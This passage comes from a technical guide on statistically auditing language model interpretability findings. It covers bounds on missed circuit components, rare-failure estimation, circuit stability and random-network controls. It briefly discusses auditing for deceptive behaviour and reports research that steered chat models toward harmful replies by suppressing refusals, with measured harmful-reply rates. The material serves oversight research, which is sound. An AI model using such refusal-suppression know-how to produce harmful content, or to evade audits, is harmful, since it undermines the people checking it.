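4. Choose a threshold, and test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least that large. The p-value is the probability of a difference this small if the effect were exactly at the threshold.
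5. Take the largest p-value among the unverified components.
6. Find the lowest threshold at which that p-value stays within the accepted risk, such as 5%. This threshold is the upper confidence bound.

The test in step 4 uses the statistic

*t* = (threshold − |difference|) / standard error

If the recorded changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of each difference is about 0.01. Suppose one component shows a difference of 0.02 and another shows 0.04, the largest of any component. At a threshold of 0.05, *t* is 3 for the first and 1 for the second, which gives p-values of 0.2% and 16%, so the auditor can't rule out a missed effect of 0.05. Raising the threshold to 0.057 lowers the largest p-value to 5%, so the auditor can report with 95% confidence that no unverified component has an effect above 0.057.

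This procedure tests every component but needs no correction for multiple testing. If a missed component has an effect above the threshold, the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion only if every test rejects its hypothesis, including the test of that component. That test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other tests to reject as well cannot make a wrong conclusion more likely.

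By the same logic, an auditor could test each of 1,000 neurons on 59 inputs instead of 194, provided the model passes only if every neuron is clean on all 59. If some neurons fail and the auditor still wants to vouch for the rest, the allowed risk of error has to be split across all 1,000 neurons, which requires the 194 inputs.

A large number of components still makes the bound looser. If none of the 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla had any effect, the largest difference among them would still be about six standard errors. The bound would then be about eight standard errors, or 0.08 in the example, compared with 0.017 for a single component that showed no difference. Halving the bound would take four times as many runs. But 10,000 runs of two ordinary forward passes each would take the single chip about three hours, compared with 30 years for patching every position.

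On Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence while varying the number of random subsets. In one test, the bound identified the largest missed component fairly early. Another test covered a whole set of prompt pairs and had no large miss, and there the bound kept falling as the number of subsets grew. Their two sets contained 100 and 120 prompt pairs, so checking 1,024 components on every pair in either set takes more than 100,000 patched runs. The diagnostic took substantially less compute.

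### When the assumptions fail

The subtraction in step 3 assumes that effects add up, so that a component contributes the same amount whatever else the auditor patches. If pairs of components interact, Kramár and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is

error = inclusion probability × sum of the component's interactions with all others

Interactions too small to notice individually can add up to a serious error. For example, a component might have a true effect of 0.1 in a model with a million components. If its interactions average −0.00001 each, they sum to −10, and at an inclusion probability of 1% the error is −0.1. The component then appears to have no effect, however many runs the auditor does.

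An auditor can look for this error by repeating the diagnostic with a 3% inclusion probability, which should triple the error. The auditor can also include the verified components in the random subsets and compare their estimated effects with their exact effects. If far more than 5% of those exact effects exceed their individual 95% bounds, the auditor shouldn't trust the bounds for the other components.

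Neither check helps with backups, which are pairs of neurons in which either one can produce a behaviour alone. A correct bound on the effects of single neurons can be close to zero even when the pair has a large effect.

The test also assumes that the averages are roughly normal. Kramár and colleagues found this "tended to be true on inspection", and suggested a bootstrap as a more reliable but slower alternative. The assumption is weakest for a component that matters on only a few prompts. If it matters on just one of 120 prompt pairs and the auditor patches it in 100 runs, there is a 43% chance that no run uses that pair. A bootstrap wouldn't help, because it can only resample the results the auditor already has. The diagnostic also bounds only the average effect, so a component that raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half appears to have no effect.

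Kramár and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and could not rule out that the largest models behave differently. An auditor of a frontier model should therefore repeat the checks above on that model before quoting a bound.

### One in a million

Rare inputs are harder, because the auditor has no list of them to rank. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes

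ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) = 2,995,731 clean trials

At one forward pass per trial, the single chip could run these trials on Chinchilla in about 12 days. The earlier 99-head concealment test would take more than three years. Passing may not be very reassuring, since a model that answers a billion queries a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

An auditor can use fewer trials by making an assumption about the failures. In importance sampling, the auditor draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for this with weights, much as Horvitz and Thompson did for unequal chances of selection. If a failing input is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Ten such failures in 1,000 draws give an estimated failure rate of one in a million.

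This estimate is unbiased as long as every failure has some chance of appearing. But if the new distribution almost never produces some kind of failure, the auditor will probably see none of them, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. To bound such failures without a further assumption, the auditor has to go back to plain sampling.

### Tests with known answers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several estimation methods against measured probabilities. Wu and Hilton gave random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words, to small language models with one, two or four layers. They used each method to estimate how often each of several hundred word-pieces would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and they measured these with 4.3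 billion runs per set-up. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

One form of importance sampling uses gradients to find which words in each position favour the target, and draws those words more often. Another takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one word at a time, so it can also find combinations of words that favour the target. In tests, the first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

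Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from activations, which doesn't require finding a failing input. Their best version splits the model's final activation on each run into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the target. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

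Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation in these tests, and both beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring the methods, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models with a score that needs no such adjustment. For the rarest events, importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero because it had found no prompt that produced the target. An auditor could easily mistake that for a clean result. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

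Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, generates new ones like them, and repeats. If each stage keeps 10%, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate.

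An auditor who worries mainly about incorrect acceptance should prefer estimates that err high, but a tendency to overestimate does not provide a confidence bound. Parulekar and Liu warn that their own estimates aren't certified bounds either. Some of the activations their method generates may not correspond to any possible prompt, and nobody has shown that the results carry over from a four-layer model to a modern one.

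### Rare answers from chat models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to ordinary chat models. It estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt, since the same prompt can produce different replies. The researchers first sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' training.

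| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model always picks the likeliest word | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a pattern to its activations that discourages refusals. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. An auditor needs white-box access to the weights to do this, but in this case it saves a lot of sampling.

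The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary replies. Some of their estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, are far too small to check this way. The counts also depend on an AI judge to recognise harmful replies.

Small changes in a request's wording also matter a great deal. The estimated chance that Phi-4 would explain how to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original request, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. An auditor who has bounded the risk for one wording therefore knows little about the risk for another.

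### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) used the worst prompts in a small test to forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment. They measured the probability of a harmful reply to each test prompt, fitted a straight line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extended it. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor.

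For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful reply one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 gets one time in a thousand. The tenfold increase in prompts has halved the logarithm of the probability. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst of 10,000 prompts will get a harmful reply about 3% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have found no harmful replies.

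Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful text, which takes one forward pass. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

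The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. They also depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, which is doubtful for attackers, who learn from one another and change their methods. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual prompt can shift it considerably.

Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their own probability estimates. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the risk from the rest, and their prediction was close. But each original request had 25 rewordings, so most original requests had rewordings on both sides of the split. This makes the task easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

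### Estimates from the weights

An auditor may also be able to estimate a failure rate without running the model on any inputs. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, reports that it made outperforming random sampling its main research goal in 2025. ARC conjectures that a method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well and with the same compute.

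The group's best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies simple layered networks, like the toy classifier described earlier but wider, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the average and spread of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate the average and spread of the first layer's activations, and how those activations vary together. It then repeats this for each later layer up to the output. More accurate versions also track how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

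In theory, for a given depth and a small enough target error, the algorithm needs less compute than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The advantage was especially large for rare events. With about as much compute as 5,695 random samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples for the same accuracy. The algorithm still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

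Auditors cannot use this method yet. Its accuracy guarantees are averages over networks with random weights, and trained weights are far from random. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for real conversations. Wu and colleagues expect that extending it to trained networks, or to networks designed to make the estimate wrong, will probably require knowing how the weights were produced. Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level already includes training checkpoints, but it is an open question whether a few would be enough.

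## Would a finding change with a different sample or method?

An auditor usually derives a circuit from one set of prompts and one set of analysis choices. Another auditor who uses different prompts or choices may get a different circuit from the same model. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation and argue that researchers should routinely report how much their circuits vary.

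### From scores to a circuit

Most automated methods take three steps:

1. Score every connection on each pair of prompts, by patching it or by estimating what patching would do.
2. Average each connection's scores over the pairs.
3. Apply a selection rule, such as keeping the connections with the highest averages.

A different random sample of prompt pairs would give slightly different averages, though this sampling variance shrinks as the sample grows. The circuit also depends on the auditor's choices, such as how to alter the prompts, which approximation to use and where to set the cut-off, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that dependence.

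Researchers compare two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. If each circuit has 20 connections and they share 15, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6.

### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B, and a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were identifying which of two named people receives something, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a span of years with a later year. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts and used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each one.

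In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact patching score across inputs was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The circuits varied too. The average overlap between two bootstrap circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

| Task | Model | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
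|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| Names | Llama | 0.39 | 66% |
| Names | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Verbs | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Verbs | Llama | 0.66 | 80% |
| Verbs | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |
| Years | Llama | 0.42 | 21% |
| Years | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |

The circuit with perfect overlap has only one connection, and excluding it lowers the mean to 0.50. Four of the Llama circuits disagree with the model on about two thirds of inputs or more, so an auditor would reject them before testing their stability.

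When the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling the old one, the average overlap rose to 0.790. This is hard to explain, because new datasets of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrap resamples. The two experiments probably differed in some other way. On the names task, the outputs of Llama's circuits also differed from the model's on only 15% of inputs in the new datasets, compared with 66% in the bootstrap. The figure of 0.561 is still a good reason to check a circuit's stability, but it doesn't reliably predict how much any particular circuit will vary.

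### Averages and cut-offs

Variation between inputs does not by itself make an average unreliable. To estimate a mean to within 10% at 95% confidence, an auditor needs approximately

inputs = (1.96 × (standard deviation / mean) / 0.10)²

This gives 97 inputs when the standard deviation is half the mean, and 385 when it equals the mean. Attribution patching on 385 prompt pairs would take about nine minutes for a model the size of Chinchilla. Reaching that precision for all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small at once would take about 2,300 pairs, which is still feasible. Connections with an average effect near zero would need far more pairs, but for those, knowing that the effect is small is enough.

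An auditor with limited compute can therefore estimate the averages, and much of the instability must come from the selection rule and the analyst's choices. Suppose the cut-off is 1.00, a connection's true average is 1.02, and its standard deviation is also 1.02. With 385 inputs, the estimate is above the cut-off only 65% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 7,000 inputs. If the true average were 1.20, the estimate would be above the cut-off almost every time with 385 inputs.

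A few borderline connections can change a circuit substantially. If 10 connections always pass and another 20 pass half the time, each circuit has about 20 connections. Two such circuits share about 15 of the 25 distinct connections found across both, an overlap of 0.6, although every average may be accurate to within a few per cent. More data narrows the borderline zone only slowly.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides some direct evidence for this explanation. It found circuits for several kinds of prompt, then ranked the connections by a separate measure of importance. Between 59% and 84% of the connections found for only one kind of prompt ranked beyond the cut-off, depending on the model. Connections found for every kind typically ranked well inside it.

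### Choices that more data cannot settle

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and tried seven combinations of settings on Llama Instruct. They compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the names task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six connections that shared only one.

Five of the seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 connections that all disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs. Such different circuits would be unlikely to have identical error rates if their connections made much difference, so the methods may have been selecting among connections that barely matter.

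A difference in size also lowers the overlap between two circuits. In the ordinary Llama model, one comparison between circuits of 448 and 7 connections gave an overlap of 0.016. That value is possible only if the larger circuit contains all seven connections of the smaller one (7/448 ≈ 0.016). An auditor should therefore report the sizes of both circuits and how much of the smaller one lies inside the larger.

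The methods are much more consistent in which connections they exclude than in which they include. Varying several settings at once for GPT-2 small on the years task produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, and the most common connection appeared in 92% of them.

Some choices of method change the question the auditor is asking. If a connection matters a lot on one prompt in ten and not at all on the others, its mean effect may be large while its median effect is zero. An auditor looking for occasional deception should use the mean, or look at the largest effects directly. Likewise, adding a little random noise to a prompt tests how the model responds to a small disturbance, while replacing a word comes closer to testing how it responds to a change of meaning. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise.

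The auditor should choose the settings before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with a few reasonable alternatives. For example, the auditor could run attribution patching, a version of it that averages the gradients at both prompts, and integrated gradients, each on 1,000 prompt pairs. Together, these would take the equivalent of 26,000 forward passes, or under three hours on the single chip.

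Circuits can also differ because the model itself works differently on different inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers of up to eight digits each. Sun avoided the cut-off by scoring every connection and comparing the rankings. The rankings differed noticeably between sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number. Moving the longer number from one side to the other also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

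If the results differ between kinds of sum, averaging over all sums would hide those differences. But an auditor would need several samples of each kind to tell real differences from noise. Ranking every connection also has a drawback, because most have almost no effect and chance largely decides their order.

### Do different circuits do the same thing?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. The researchers tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contains five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed set, with three samples of each kind for each model. They then used ACDC, an automated search that removes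 connections one by one, to obtain 75 circuits.

Circuits from different samples of the same word-frequency band had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model but only 0.385 in the largest. Using a different band lowered the overlap by at most 0.032, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Yet a circuit from one sample was almost exactly as accurate on prompts from another sample of the same band. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of prompt recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

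A method that can't detect differences would give the same result, so the researchers also tested the method on a case with a known difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the two skills relied on different parts of the model. Circuits for the same skill had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different skills, and the connections specific to one skill did not help with the other. A smaller experiment with verb agreement in the Pythia models broadly repeated the main finding.

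This is good evidence that circuits with low overlap can share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that they are interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. An auditor who tested only common words would have a circuit that often fails on rarer ones.

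The circuits also seem to fail on different prompts. In the four larger models, they were right on 88% to 96% of prompts from their own band, and two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. If their errors were independent, the second range would be about 79% to 92%. Two equally accurate circuits can therefore predict different failures, which matters if the auditor wants to use a circuit to find rare failures.

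The choice of test can hide a circuit's failures. A strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a looser one also keeps every other outgoing connection of the same components. When the circuit contained only the connections common to all five kinds of prompt, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under the looser test. An auditor checking a claim about connections should use the strict test.

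### A method designed for consistency

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, which looks for gradient directions shared by several paraphrases, to find the same circuit however the prompts are worded. They scored it by how well it ranked 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had linked to the names task. With 2 to 15 paraphrases and three random seeds, the average score stayed between 0.65 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. A more direct check would compare the circuits the method finds from different samples of prompts, and do the same for attribution patching.

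A stable score across different numbers of paraphrases is reassuring, but the top-ranked heads can change without changing the score. Attribution patching and its variants scored higher, at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.69 for the new method in the main comparison. Matching a known circuit is also a limited test if several circuits work equally well.

The method's second stage, which sorts 168 parts of the model into groups by the tasks they serve, is quite sensitive to the analyst's choices. Lowering one threshold by 20% moved 36 parts to another group. Using the minimum instead of the mean in one calculation cut the verb-agreement group from 60 parts to 8. This evidence doesn't yet establish that the method produces more consistent circuits than attribution patching.

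### When unlimited data would not help

Suppose a model performs a task in ten steps and has two interchangeable connections for each. Picking one connection per step gives 2^10 = 1,024 circuits, all equally good. Two circuits picked at random would share five of their ten connections on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that several answers fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

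*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises earlier work in which Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation of some very small networks trained on logical functions. They found many circuits that made no errors and several interpretations of each circuit, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. Nobody can check a language model this exhaustively. Unstable circuits in a language model are consistent with non-identifiability, but sampling noise and poor approximations could also cause them.

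A stable circuit is not necessarily unique either. A method might return the same one of the 1,024 circuits every time, for example because it always tests connections in the same order, and that circuit would pass any bootstrap check.

Several useful claims don't require a unique circuit. An auditor can test whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers on a fresh random sample, and the result holds even if other circuits also reproduce them. The average effect of patching a named component is also well defined once the auditor fixes the population, the replacement value and the measure. A small effect is harder to interpret because other components may be compensating for the patched one.

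The auditor can also test the model without the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing a circuit's connections cut accuracy on the copying task to below 1% in all 75 cases. If a developer says it has disabled the circuit behind some dishonest behaviour, the auditor should test whether the behaviour persists, since the model may still produce it by another route.

An auditor who finds one circuit can't conclude that the model works only in this way, or that the components outside the circuit play no part. Even if two circuits differ, the auditor would still have to test each circuit on the other's inputs to show that the model uses two mechanisms.

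### Is an overlap of 0.8 enough?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between at least 100 bootstrap circuits is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. In their bootstrap results, only the circuit with a single connection passes.

The threshold can also favour less accurate circuits. None of the five Pythia models reached an overlap of 0.8 on the copying task. The smallest model came closest, at 0.795, but its circuits were right on only 42% of prompts. The 410-million-parameter model's circuits were right on 96% of prompts, with an overlap of 0.446. Very large circuits pass almost automatically, since two random selections of 90% of a model's connections have an overlap of about 0.82.

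A minimum of 0.8 makes sense when the auditor's claim depends on the exact connections, for example when a developer plans to monitor or remove them. For other claims, the auditor would do better to report how often each connection appears in the bootstrap circuits and test the circuit's accuracy on fresh inputs. If a connection appears in 95 of 100 circuits, the method selects it consistently, but this does not mean 95% confidence that the model's behavior depends on it.

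### The cost of a bootstrap

Rerunning the whole analysis 100 times would be wasteful. One run of integrated gradients on 1,000 prompt pairs takes as much compute as 16,000 forward passes, or about 1.6 hours for Chinchilla on the single chip. A hundred runs would take more than six days.

Each pair's scores are the same in every resample, so the auditor can calculate them once and store them. For each of 100 resamples, the auditor can then draw 1,000 pairs with replacement, average their scores and apply the selection rule. The model runs for 1.6 hours in total, and the rest is simple arithmetic. For GPT-2 small, scores for every connection on 1,000 pairs take up about 130 megabytes. For Chinchilla, scores for every attention head and feed-forward block take up about 21 megabytes.

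The auditor can also use the stored scores to try other cut-offs, or the median instead of the mean, with almost no extra computation. Testing a different approximation or a different way of altering the prompts requires new scores. If the prompts come from a few templates, the auditor should resample whole templates.

Testing the circuits takes more compute than scoring the components. Running each of the 100 circuits on 299 fresh pairs would take about 30,000 patched passes, so an auditor with little compute might test only the circuit they report.

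The shortcut doesn't work for ACDC, because whether it keeps a connection depends on which ones it has already removed. Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 each, so 100 bootstrap runs for a single circuit would take nearly 1,000 GPU-hours even on these small models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead recommends doing at least three runs on separate samples, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

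## How can an auditor tell a real finding from an artefact?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found points in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A finding can be an artefact of this kind even if it is stable from one sample to the next.

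The paper collects examples of artefacts from most of the field's methods. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to the output, can still look sensible after researchers randomise the weights. Probes can recover information from random networks with high accuracy. Exhaustive searches find circuits in random toy networks as well as trained ones, and some methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed on an untrained network.

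### Features of an untrained model

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to sparse autoencoders trained on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature in words, and each description's score measured how well it predicted where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

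A random network still responds consistently to each word, so an autoencoder can find features that are active on a single word and easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which didn't happen in the random ones. An auditor who finds a "deception" feature should therefore check that it responds to more than the word "lie".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they froze each feature's pattern at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their feature descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe could use only a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to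 edit what the model knew. Good scores therefore can't certify an autoencoder's features, though trained features may still be meaningful, since the rest of each partly random autoencoder could still learn.

The same paper tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones, so an auditor looking for signs of a rare behaviour may miss them.

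### Comparing a finding with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on many random networks and comparing the results:

p-value = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tested)

With 19 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 5%. With 99 it is 1%.

The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. Probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. In a Pythia model, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places already worked fairly well (R² of about 0.45) on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each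 word-piece before the first layer. Random layers reduced R² to about 0.38, while probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than probes on the random ones.

If an auditor only needs a detector, it doesn't matter whether the information came from the prompt or from the model's own computation. But to claim that the model represents its own dishonesty, the auditor needs the probe to do better than probes trained on the random networks. If it doesn't, the model may still have such a representation, because the test may have been too weak to detect it.

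Different controls rule out different explanations.

| Control | What stays the same | What it rules out if the real result is clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The probe fitted chance patterns |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | The text and architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Also what the model has learned about single words | The information was there before the first layer |
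| An earlier training checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | The result predates the training under investigation |
| Random directions | The trained model and the size of the change | Any change of that size would have the same effect |

An auditor can check an intervention by comparing its effect with those of random directions. Suppose adding a "deception direction" to a model's activations makes its answers less honest. The auditor can instead add each of 99 random directions of the same length, and if none has as large an effect, the p-value is 1%. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most of what the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues also drew random directions that varied in the same way as real activations, which makes the test harder to pass.

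Shuffling labels needs no further forward passes, because the auditor can reuse saved activations. Running 99 random networks on 1,000 examples takes 99,000 forward passes, or about ten hours on the single chip for a model the size of Chinchilla. The developer also has to allow these runs. Testing each of Chinchilla's 80 layers separately, with the allowed risk of a false positive split among them, would require about 1,600 random networks. Comparing the real model's best layer with the best layer of each random network is better, because it requires only 19 random networks.

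Beating a random network is an easy test to pass, as the paper acknowledges. It also recommends stating exactly which question an explanation answers, how large its remaining errors are, how uncertain it is and whether other explanations fit equally well. Comparison with a random network can't help with the last of these, since two interchangeable circuits in a trained model can both beat it.

### Five tests of a circuit

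Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests for a circuit that somebody has already proposed:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit should do the task as well as the full model, so each should score higher on about half the inputs. The test allows the circuit a win rate between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** With the circuit removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
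- **Minimality:** Every connection should matter. To get a comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from them. Removing one of the circuit's own connections should have a larger effect than 90% of these removals.
- **Sufficiency:** The circuit should match the model's scores more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do.
- **Partial necessity:** Removing the circuit should do more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits.

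They tried the tests on six circuits. Two come from networks that researchers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit is known. The other four come from trained models. Two of these do the names and years tasks described earlier, one continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text (induction), and one predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation (docstring).

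| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Names | Years | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: beats random circuits with this share of the model's connections | Not reported | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the rest of the model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
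| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The caption of the original's table for the first three tests misstates what a tick means. According to the caption, a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis, which in these tests is that the circuit is good, but the ticks mark the circuits that passed. For example, the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is far too high to reject the null hypothesis, and the appendix counts retaining the null hypothesis as a pass. The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear because the circuit passes in the table and the main text but fails in the appendix, where fewer than half of its connections stand out from the random ones.

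The four circuits from trained models are clearly better than random selections, but they are not exact accounts of how the models work. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the years circuit, and a fifth of those in the names circuit, without making either much less faithful to the model. The necessity results depend on the replacement values. When the researchers replaced activations with those from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the names or years circuit alone. This odd result disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead.

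### Reversing the equivalence test

The equivalence test assumes that the circuit is equivalent to the model until the data show otherwise, so a smaller sample makes the test easier to pass. With six inputs or fewer, no circuit can fail at the 5% level, even one that loses to the model on every input. With ten inputs, a circuit fails only if it wins on at most one or at least nine of them. The names circuit beat the model on 24% of inputs, far outside the allowed range, yet a circuit with that win rate would pass a ten-input test 73% of the time.

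The independence and minimality tests can also pass a circuit because they failed to detect a real problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 sequences, which makes the pass weaker evidence. In the minimality test, the correction for testing many connections also makes it easier for a circuit to pass, because it makes an unnecessary connection harder to identify.

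As with failure rates, the auditor should start by assuming the opposite of the claim, here that the circuit differs from the model. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the standard method, two one-sided tests. The auditor chooses the largest difference, in either direction, that would be too small to matter, which sets a range around zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends fixing this range in advance. The auditor then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference lies above the range and that it lies below. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the circuit and the model are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the range.

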